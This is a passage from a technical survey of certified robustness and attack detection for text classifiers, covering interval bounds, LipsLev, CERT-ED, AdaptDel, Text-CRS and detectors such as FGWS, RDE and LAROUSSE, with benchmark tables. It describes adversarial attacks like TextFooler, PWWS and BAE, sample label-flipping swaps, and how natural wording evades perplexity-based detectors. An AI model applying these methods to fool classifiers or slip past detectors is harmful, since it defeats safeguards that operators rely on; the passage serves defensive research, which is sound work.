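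| Standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation with random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Training on interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The last column is the true robust accuracy, which researchers can rarely measure. After adversarial training against HotFlip, the classifier seemed almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered text, but the attack had missed a successful variant for about half the sentences. One such variant changed "seen" to "sern" and changed the predicted label from negative to positive. With synonym swaps, which produce far fewer variants, accuracy was 76.8% under the attack and 74.6% under the exhaustive check.

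Huang and colleagues' proof covers character substitutions, such as "sern" for "seen", but not deletions ("sen") or insertions ("se en"). Training on interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on the film reviews and 2 on AG News. The team used only shallow convolutional networks and expected the bounds to be looser for deeper ones.

### Limiting how much each edit can change the score

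*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) tried to extend the keyboard method to all character edits. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) The extended method had to run most of the network on every version of a text with one edit, and an AG News item could have up to 85,686 of these, compared with 722 keyboard typos. The method took slightly longer than classifying every version, which gives an exact answer. It also handles only one edit, because moving the points further out no longer covers several.

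Their own method, LipsLev, avoids listing the variants by limiting how fast the score can change. Let $g(S)$ be the classifier's margin on text $S$, meaning the score for the correct label minus the highest other score. If one edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then

$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le G \cdot d(S, S')$$

where $d$ is the edit distance. The label can't change until the edits have used up the whole margin, so the certified radius is $g(S)/G$, rounded down.

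To find $G$, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated a limit for each layer and multiplied the limits. Edit distance applies only to symbols, but the layers inside a network produce sequences of vectors, so the researchers used a similar distance for vectors. This ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty) lines up two sequences, fills gaps with zeros and adds up the differences. For the sequences $(3, 5)$ and $(5)$, where each vector is a single number, matching the two fives and pairing the 3 with a zero gives the smallest total, so the distance is 3.

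The layers of their convolutional network have the following limits.

- **Embeddings.** Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence by the length of that character's embedding. A replacement changes it by the distance between two embeddings. The limit is the largest of these values over the whole alphabet.
- **Convolution.** The layer slides a window along the text, and each character appears once at every place in the window. The limit is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for those places.
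- **ReLU and addition.** Replacing negative numbers with zero can't increase the distance, and neither can adding up the vectors from all positions, so both have a limit of 1.
- **Final scores.** The limit is the norm of the difference between the weights for the two labels.

Suppose the embeddings have a limit of 1.2, the convolution 0.8 and the final layer 2.5. Then $G = 1.2 \times 0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.4$. If a news item has a margin of 6.0, its certified radius is $6.0/2.4 = 2.5$, rounded down to 2 edits. Two edits leave a margin of at least 1.2, but a third could bring it to $-1.2$ and change the label.

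Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large for useful certificates. On single sentences from film reviews, an ordinarily trained network had 87.2% clean accuracy and a $G$ of 129, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by its limit throughout training, so that no edit could change the margin by more than 1. In the example, the division alone would reduce the margin from 6.0 to 2.5 and leave the radius the same. But when the rate is fixed during training, the network can reduce the loss only by learning weights that give larger margins at that rate. They also tried penalizing a large $G$ in the training loss, which produced either accurate networks with almost no certificates or networks that gave nearly every text the same label.

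The table shows results for the setting that certified the most texts at one edit. An exhaustive check supplied the exact robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
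| Fake-News articles | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

LipsLev certified an AG News item in about a hundredth of a second, while checking every possible single edit took 29 seconds. But the network that allows this speed is about 20 points less accurate on AG News than an undefended RoBERTa classifier, which scores about 95%. LipsLev also certifies fewer than two thirds of the AG News items that are robust to one edit. A strong attack with two edits left accuracy at 46.47%, so the true figure for two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

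Longer texts are easier to certify, probably because each character matters less in them. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles, but a test on 1,000 articles gave similar results, with about 4% certified at ten edits.

LipsLev does not extend to BERT or other transformers. Their tokenizers group characters into larger units, and nobody has bounded how much one edit can change the resulting tokens. Self-attention also has no finite maximum rate of change for LipsLev to use, because it multiplies values computed from the input by each other. Squaring a number does the same, and the slope of $x^2$ grows without limit as $x$ grows. Researchers could drop the tokenizer and feed single characters to a transformer, but transformers do badly on character-level tasks. Even adding more convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy, and all the results above come from networks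 with one convolutional layer.

### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can cover insertions and deletions if its random changes can alter the length of the text. RS-Del, a 2023 method for recognising malware, repeatedly deletes random parts of a file, classifies what remains each time and takes a vote. CERT-ED applies this method to text and extends the proof from two labels to any number.

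The software deletes each word independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and closes the gaps. A deleted word therefore leaves no trace, whereas a masked word leaves a symbol behind. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the software deletes all of them, and what remains is a random selection from the words that the two texts share. The classifier then gives the same labels as it would have before the attack. Only the other $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$ of the votes can change. As in SAFER, the leader's original lead $D$ must be more than twice that share:

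$$D > 2(1 - p_{\text{del}}^r), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_{\text{del}}^r > 1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

Because $p_{\text{del}}$ is below 1, $p_{\text{del}}^r$ shrinks as $r$ grows, and the certified radius is the largest $r$ that still meets the condition.

If the attacker inserts $r$ words instead, the software removes all of them from a copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and the vote on such copies is the same as the original vote. These copies contribute at least $p_{\text{del}}^r D$ to the leader's lead, and the other copies can reduce it by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. If the attacker deletes words, the original text has the extra words, and the same reasoning applies with the two texts swapped. The table gives results for a deletion rate of 90% when the leader has 95% of the votes against 5%, so that $D = 0.9$.

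| Attacker's edits | Condition | $p_{\text{del}}^r$ must exceed | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements only | $p_{\text{del}}^r > 1 - D/2$ | 0.55 | 5 words |
| Insertions only | $p_{\text{del}}^r > 1/(1+D)$ | 0.53 | 6 words |
| Deletions only | $p_{\text{del}}^r > 1 - D$ | 0.10 | 21 words |

Deletions do the least damage because every random copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original, so that copy already counted towards the original vote. Replacements do the most damage because each one removes a word and adds another. Huang and colleagues show that replacements are the worst case for any mixture of edits, so this text's certificate covers any five edits.

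CERT-ED estimates the vote shares by sampling, so its guarantee is statistical, as with other smoothing methods. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies per text and a 95% confidence level. They trained RoBERTa on texts with missing words and tried several deletion rates. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by median certified radius in words.

| Deletion rate | AG News | IMDB reviews | Spam emails | Unreliable news (LUN) |
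|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 | 99.3%, 0 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 | 98.9%, 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 96.1%, 10 |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 | 86.9%, 19 |

As with masking, certifying even one replacement requires a deletion rate above 50%. At 99%, a typical 38-word AG News item usually loses every word, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. A 228-word spam email keeps about two words, which is often enough to recognise it as spam.

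These radii are similar to RanMASK's, but they also cover insertions and deletions, so a certificate for two edits includes many more texts than one for two replacements. Deleting words also shortens the copies, which made CERT-ED about three times as fast as RanMASK.

CERT-ED's wider guarantee did not always give better results against real attacks. On AG News, RanMASK had 77.3% accuracy and CERT-ED had 67.9% under Clare, an attack that can insert words as well as replace them. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to CERT-ED's speed, which let Clare send it about twice as many queries within the time limit set for every attack.

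CERT-ED also covers misspellings, since a misspelt word counts as one replacement however many letters are wrong. Splitting "foolish" into "f oolish" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. The software could delete single characters instead of words, but most classifiers would perform poorly on the resulting text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del to their character-level networks with a deletion rate of 90%, clean accuracy on AG News fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and only 4.60% of the items had a certificate for one edit. On film-review sentences, however, RS-Del certified 22.40%, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev. The comparison probably understates RS-Del's performance, because it seems to have used networks trained on text with no deletions.

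### Changing the deletion rate with the length

A single deletion rate is a poor fit for texts of very different lengths. At 95%, a 400-word article keeps about 20 words, while a 40-word one keeps two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore made the rate depend on the number of words, $|x|$:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\text{min}},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

When the deletion rate is above its minimum, $p_{\text{min}}$, this keeps about $k$ words from each text. For example, with a minimum of 90% and $k = 23$, the rate is 90% for a 230-word review and 95% for a 460-word review. With a unanimous vote, the largest possible radius is 6 words for the shorter review and 13 for the longer one. For a 100-word review, the formula would give a rate of only 77%, so the 90% minimum applies.

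The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting words also changes the deletion rate. If an attacker adds two words to the 460-word review, the rate rises slightly. Even when the software deletes both new words, it chooses which other words to delete with slightly different probabilities than before, so those copies no longer cancel out exactly.

Huang and colleagues handle this with the knapsack argument that also applies to masking. How much more or less likely a copy becomes depends only on how many words it keeps, so they can rank copies by length alone. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's share after the attack and an upper limit on the runner-up's.

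The result depends on how many insertions, deletions and replacements are made, but not on the words involved. Three edits therefore require checking only ten combinations, such as two insertions and one deletion. The software checks one edit, then two, and so on until some combination fails. According to the paper's text, it then returns the previous radius, meaning the previous number of edits, but the printed pseudocode returns the radius that failed, which would be one too high.

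A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, spam emails, IMDB reviews and unreliable news. On average, the mean certified radius was over 50% larger than with fixed-rate deletion or masking, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 2%. On Yelp, most of the gain came from the longest quarter of the reviews.

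They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about four or five more edits. Each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million to ten million, because it can put any word from a large vocabulary almost anywhere in the text.

### Separate proofs for each operation

Edit distance is an awkward measure of reordering because moving one word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Shuffling a sentence can therefore easily exceed any of the radii above. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead treats substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion as four operations and gives each its own kind of random change.

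| Operation | Random change |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, choosing similar ones more often than distant ones |
| Reordering | Shuffle word positions, with every order equally likely |
| Insertion | Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings |
| Deletion | Set the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero |

The method pads or cuts each text to a fixed length and describes every attack as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the embeddings. An insertion, for example, moves a blank padding symbol to the new position and turns it into a word. The certified radius then has different units for different operations. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard formula for the radius is

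$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.82. This is a distance in embedding space, and how many inserted words it covers depends on their embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for Text-CRS in tests with five attacks, using LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB reviews. This figure isn't comparable with CERT-ED's results. An insertion near the start of a text moves every later word, so a guarantee against insertions anywhere must allow for much reordering as well as the new word's embedding. Text-CRS covers only some of the texts within a given edit distance, so Huang and colleagues found that it guarantees nothing against general edits.

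The table compares the methods in this section.

| Method | Edits covered | Guarantee | Models | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds for typos | Replacing letters with neighbouring keys | Certain | Shallow convolutional networks | 2 or 3 letters |
| LipsLev | Inserting, deleting or replacing characters | Certain | Convolutional networks, mostly with one layer | 0 characters on short news items, 2 or 3 on long articles |
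| CERT-ED | Inserting, deleting or replacing words | Statistical | Any classifier; tested on RoBERTa | 2 or 3 words on AG News and IMDB, up to 10 on spam |
| AdaptDel | Inserting, deleting or replacing words | Statistical | Any classifier; tested on RoBERTa | Over 50% larger on average than with a fixed rate |
| Text-CRS | Substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, each with its own proof | Statistical | Any classifier; tested on LSTM and BERT | Different units for each operation |

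## What does a certificate leave unprotected?

A certificate proves that a classifier gives the same label to every text in a stated set. It doesn't prove that the label is right, and it offers no protection against changes outside the set. A certificate from randomized smoothing also has a small chance of being wrong.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A classifier that labels every film review positive would receive a certificate for every review, at any radius, because no change to the text could alter its answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use such a classifier to show that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Researchers can avoid mistaking certified answers for correct ones in tests, where they know the true labels, but an operator doesn't have those labels for incoming texts.

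The operator also sees only the text that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. Suppose this text has a certificate for two replaced words. If the attacker replaced at most two, the original text is inside the certified set, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The certificate doesn't guarantee the original's label if the attacker replaced more. With synonym lists, the lists must also be symmetric. Ye and colleagues assume that they are, but with lists of nearest neighbours, "picture" can be on the list for "film" when "film" is not on the list for "picture".

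An attacked text can therefore be certified for the wrong label, although the attacker has to make more changes to achieve this than to change the label alone. If the original and the attacked text have different labels, each certified within a radius of two words, they must differ in at least five words. If they differed in only four, some text would be two changes away from each of them, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

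Cullen and colleagues add that publishing the radius helps attackers by letting them skip the changes inside it, which cannot work. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, and argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal an operator gets. But a missing certificate is weak evidence too. Yang and colleagues, whose attack fooled BERT on most IMDB reviews, also randomly changed up to a quarter of the words in each review. For about nine reviews in ten, at least 90% of these variants kept the correct label. Most uncertified texts are probably safe from accidental rewording, but not from an attacker who searches for the rare variant that changes the label.

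### The chance of a false certificate

At its 1% error rate, SAFER could falsely certify up to about 100 of every 10,000 texts that aren't robust. An attacker who submits 100 borderline texts has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

This limit is the easiest to fix. With SAFER's 5,000 samples, reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the allowance for sampling error only from 0.046 to 0.076, so few texts would lose their certificates.

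Interval bounds involve no sampling, but the software that computes them can still contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that anyone can check a successful attack by running the classifier on it, whereas a report that no attack exists may only be the result of a bug in the verification program. Such errors can easily be published. The RanMASK radii, for example, appear to be one word too high.

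### When the attacker has a different synonym list

Most certificates against word swaps assume that the attacker uses the defender's synonym list. Li and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters in their 2021 comparison of defences, released as the software package TextDefender. The attackers took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. The defenders either used the same list or built their own from ordinary GloVe embeddings, which don't push antonyms apart. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers on AG News items under two attacks.

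| Defence | TextFooler, list unknown | TextFooler, list known | TextBugger, list unknown | TextBugger, list known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

An undefended BERT classifier scored 19.1% under TextFooler. Relative to that baseline, each defence lost more than half its benefit when the defender had to guess the attacker's list. Knowing the list lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

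The two lists were not very different. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Li and colleagues don't give the share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders had prepared for, which would be more useful.

These results don't refute any certificate. DNE and ASCC are forms of adversarial training and provide no certificate. SAFER does provide one, but it covers only swaps on SAFER's own list, so an attacker with a different list can make swaps outside it. Li and colleagues also ran SAFER without its certification step, averaging the classifier's scores over 100 altered copies of each text. The experiment shows how much practical protection depends on the attacker using the defender's list, which no operator can enforce. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests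 keep the attacker's list secret from the defender.

### Do the permitted changes keep the meaning?

A defender could prepare for more attackers by using a longer list of substitutes, but it would include more words that change a text's meaning, and the proof can't detect this. Ye and colleagues expect every permitted variant to mean the same as the original, and Jia and colleagues chose substitutes that were likely to preserve the label.

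In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked such lists against the WordNet dictionary. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in counter-fitted embeddings, they found an average of 0.22 synonyms that fitted the word's sense in the sentence and 1.01 that fitted a different sense. Most of the rest were neither synonyms nor other forms of the same word. WordNet is a strict standard, and nobody rated these words, so some may be acceptable in context. In one attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, 75.4% of the swaps still used the wrong sense of the word, similar to changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it".

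Similarity thresholds remove few of these errors. Chiang and Lee found that embedding similarity separated synonyms from antonyms well but was poor at telling the right sense of a word from the wrong one. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses as a second check gave sentences with antonyms almost the same scores as sentences with synonyms.

Studies with human readers support this, although their results depend heavily on the question asked. In Jin and colleagues' labelling test, readers gave original and attacked texts the same label 85% of the time on an inference task and 92% on film reviews. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) instead asked readers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". In one example,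 TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". The genetic attack's low score matters for certification because Jia and colleagues based their substitution lists on that attack.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by requiring a similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and by adding a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. SAFER's lists use a threshold of 0.8, in a slightly different embedding space, so they probably include many swaps that these readers would have rejected.

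Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, reached an even harsher verdict by asking people about one swap at a time. When people could see the surrounding words, they at least somewhat agreed that 24% of TextFooler's swaps preserved the meaning. If swaps are independent, an attack with three swaps preserves the meaning $0.24^3$, or 1.4%, of the time. Averaging over attacks of different lengths, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods change the meaning. This test is too strict for a classifier, because a news item can change its meaning and still be about sport.

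In *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), five people rated each of 5,581 texts that had fooled a classifier, to check whether the original label still applied. It did for about 81% of the abusive comments but only about 51% of the texts labelled for sentiment. Abusive comments probably kept their label more often because many contain several insults, and an attack may disguise only one.

The 51% figure is likely too low. On the film reviews, a neutral rating counted as a changed label, and there were no ratings of the unaltered texts for comparison. Even DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, appeared to change the label of 42% of single-sentence film reviews. Misspellings don't usually mislead people that much. *HotFlip* (2017) reports that character edits lowered readers' median accuracy only from 87.49% to 85.71%. But the rating method can't explain the differences between attacks.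 BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, preserved the label in 31% of the single-sentence reviews, compared with 58% for DeepWordBug.

People also struggle to write good adversarial examples by hand. In an experiment in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants fooled a sentiment classifier with word swaps about half the time. Independent readers found that only 58% of these successful examples still had the intended sentiment.

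### The harm of a constant answer

A classifier that is robust to a word swap gives the wrong answer when the swap changes the true label. One attack in Asthana and colleagues' collection changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack in the benchmark, although the classifier was right both times. A certificate that covered this swap would guarantee that the classifier labels both sentences negative, which is wrong for the second.

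Certificates for arbitrary replacements, such as those from RanMASK and CERT-ED, cover every swap of this kind. This usually does no harm in a long review, because many other words express the same opinion. In a four-word sentence, one word can decide the correct label, so an accurate classifier shouldn't have a certificate for even one replacement. The radii on short film reviews may therefore be small partly because a replacement can change the correct label.

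A certificate doesn't cover attacks that use synonyms missing from its list. A longer list covers more attacks, but if it pairs words with different meanings, certified training pushes the network to treat them alike, which can make it less accurate on ordinary text. The certificate then requires a wrong answer whenever swapping those words changes the correct label.

### Why no word-level set covers paraphrase

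An attacker can also keep the meaning and replace nearly all the words. "The plot makes no sense" and "I couldn't follow the story at all" mean much the same thing, but replacing individual words with synonyms won't turn one into the other. Morris and colleagues therefore treat paraphrase as a separate kind of attack with no limit on edit distance.

A larger certified radius wouldn't help. Turning the first sentence into the second takes seven word edits, and seven edits can also turn a five-word sentence into any text of up to seven words, including "I loved every minute of it". A certificate that covered the paraphrase would therefore hold only if the classifier also labeled that sentence negative.

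A certificate for paraphrases would need to define the permitted texts by meaning instead of by the number of edits. Interval bounds need a region that contains every permitted text, and smoothing needs a measure of how much the random variants of two permitted texts overlap. Nobody has described all the paraphrases of a sentence precisely enough for either calculation. The gap matters in practice because guided rewrites can fool even large language models, as Sultana and colleagues found.

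### What a certified answer costs

The methods also differ greatly in how much computing they need for each text.

| Method | To label a text | To certify the label | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | One ordinary pass | One pass that computes two limits for every value | Mostly small, specially trained networks |
| Lipschitz bounds | One ordinary pass | Almost no extra work | Few network designs |
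| Randomized smoothing | Tens to thousands of passes | Hundreds or thousands of passes | Computing cost |
| Checking every variant | One ordinary pass | One pass per variant | Very few changed words |

Lipschitz bounds take little compute because the limit on how fast the score can change is fixed once training ends. Cullen and colleagues note that such methods can be ten or more times as fast as smoothing, but often certify smaller radii.

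Exhaustive checking takes much longer with each additional changed word. With BERT and up to five synonyms per word, Yang and colleagues needed an average of about 3 seconds to certify an IMDB review against one changed word, 4 minutes against two, and 1 hour 47 minutes against three.

Smoothing classifies each altered copy separately, so the work can be split among many processors. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A forum that certified a million comments a day with 5,000 copies each would have to run five billion classifications a day. Smoothing needs only enough memory for the model itself, whereas interval bounds need extra memory that grows with the network.

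The forum could save money by certifying only the most important comments, but it would still have to classify dozens or hundreds of copies of every other comment to take the vote.

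## How do detection and restoration work?

A detector computes a score for each incoming text and flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. Several detectors also restore the text, because an edit that removes an attack can also reveal it. For example, if replacing an odd word with a plain synonym changes the classifier's prediction, an attacker may have swapped in the odd word.

A detector can catch every attack by flagging every text, so the share of attacks it catches means little without its false-positive rate, the share of unaltered texts it flags. Researchers often fix one of the two figures and report the other.

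### Replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that word-swapping attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When the PWWS attack altered IMDB reviews to fool RoBERTa, the words it replaced typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data. The substitutes that appeared there at all typically appeared about 150 times. Attackers don't deliberately choose rare words, but a classifier has few training examples of them and is probably more likely to misinterpret them.

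Mozes and colleagues' method, FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), reverses this tendency in three steps.

1. Mark every word in the text $X$ that appears in the training data less often than a set limit.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Replace the word with the most common of these, provided that it is more common than the original. Call the new text $X'$.
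3. Classify both texts. If $y$ is the predicted label for $X$, flag the text as attacked when the confidence in $y$ falls by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

For example, RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS marked the two rare words and replaced them with "smart" and "sweet", which happened to recover the original sentence. Confidence in the negative label fell from 56.3% to 0.1%, so FGWS would flag the text at any threshold below 0.562. The substitutes are poor synonyms in this context, but FGWS could undo the swaps because its list contained the same pairs.

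Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On IMDB test reviews, it detected 76.4% of PWWS attacks and 81.5% of genetic attacks on RoBERTa, with a false-positive rate of 9.3%. On the single-sentence reviews of SST-2, it detected 65.6% of PWWS attacks and 57.0% of genetic attacks, with a false-positive rate of 11.4%. Classifying the transformed text also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%, while lowering its accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 points.

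FGWS doesn't work on misspellings. A misspelt word isn't a real word, so the method can't find a synonym for it (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *TextDefense*).

### Looking for words with too much influence

An attack that changes only a few words needs each of them to have a large effect on the classifier. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) measure this effect by hiding one word at a time behind an "unknown" symbol. Their score for a word $x_i$, called the word-level differential reaction (WDR), is the margin by which the predicted label $y^*$ still leads once the word is hidden:

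$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \ne y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. A negative margin means that hiding the word changes the label. In one negative review, an attacker changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

| Word hidden (original / attacked) | Margin for "negative", original review | Margin for "positive", attacked review |
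|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The original review is still classified as negative without its strongest word, because other words support the same label. In the attacked review, hiding either substitute restores the correct label.

Mosca and colleagues sort the margins for all the words in a text and pass the list to a small machine-learning model, which classifies the text as attacked or unaltered. They trained this model on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT. In one test it caught 95.2% of attacks and flagged 10.5% of unaltered reviews. A lower threshold raised these figures to 98.4% and 17.7%. The model also detected attacks it had not been trained on, including 97.3% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler.

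The detector did much worse on short film reviews. It caught 85.1% of PWWS attacks, but its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 74.1%. Half the test texts were unaltered, so these figures imply that it flagged roughly 45% of the unaltered reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only a few words that matter, so an ordinary word can have as much influence as an attacker's substitute.

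TextDefense, by Shen and colleagues, uses a related signal based on the same word-importance scores as TextFooler. In an ordinary text, most words usually score near zero, with perhaps a few high scores for task-relevant words. In an attacked text, many irrelevant words also score high. TextDefense summarises the scores with an entropy measure and flags texts above a threshold. It can use a sample of the words to save time.

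### Measuring distance from ordinary texts

A classifier's last hidden layer represents each text as a list of numbers, or features. BERT produces 768 of them. Training texts with the same label tend to form a cluster in this space. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered text often ends up near the boundary between clusters, where there are few training texts. (An attacker who knows about the detector can push the text further across.)

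Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fit a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. If class $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, a text with features $z$ is less likely under that distribution when its squared Mahalanobis distance is larger:

$$(z-\mu_k)^T \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

This distance accounts for how widely the training texts spread in each direction. Suppose a class has mean $(0,0)$ and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The point $(2,0)$ has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable. The point $(0,2)$ has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but its squared distance here is $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

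Estimating the covariance of 768 features is difficult. Some combinations of features barely vary across the training texts, so inverting the covariance matrix turns small errors into very large distances. A few stray training texts can also pull the mean away from the main cluster. Yoo and colleagues' method, robust density estimation (RDE), addresses both problems.

1. Compute the features of the training texts.
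2. Use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most, to reduce them to 100 numbers.
3. For each class, find the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the most compact group. Calculate the mean and covariance from these texts alone.
4. Flag a new text if its features are too unlikely under the distribution for its predicted class.

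The calculation takes about 25 seconds, and RDE needs no attacked texts to fit its distributions. The two corrections greatly improve detection on short texts. With BERT classifying SST-2 sentences and a false-positive rate of 10%, a plain Gaussian caught 33.3% of TextFooler attacks. Reducing the features raised this to 61.3%, and excluding the stray texts raised it to 66.1%.

### Detection rates on shared benchmarks

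Yoo and colleagues released a benchmark of ready-made attacks so that researchers can test detectors on the same texts. The attacks include BAE, which takes replacement words from BERT, and TF-adjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues designed to preserve meaning. The table shows the share of successful attacks on BERT that each detector caught at a 10% false-positive rate. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here GPT-2.

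| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDB | BAE | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | TF-adjusted | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 75.7% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| AG News | PWWS | 70.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| AG News | BAE | 31.2% | 64.3% | 96.6% |
| AG News | TF-adjusted | 32.8% | 63.8% | 98.2% |
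| SST-2 | TextFooler | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

TF-adjusted produced too few successful attacks on SST-2 to test. On the longer texts, RDE caught almost all of TF-adjusted's attacks, even though their wording is more natural than TextFooler's. Natural wording does make detection by perplexity fail, and it weakens FGWS because the substitutes are less rare. FGWS did best against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, where FGWS also gets some of its own. FGWS also had an advantage because Yoo and colleagues tuned its frequency limit on examples of each attack.

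Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, replaced the Gaussian with a measure called halfspace-mass depth. Their detector, LAROUSSE, repeatedly cuts the feature space in two with a random flat boundary. Each time, it records what share of the training texts in the predicted class lies on the same side as the new text, then averages the shares:

$$D(z, P) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[P(H)\right]$$

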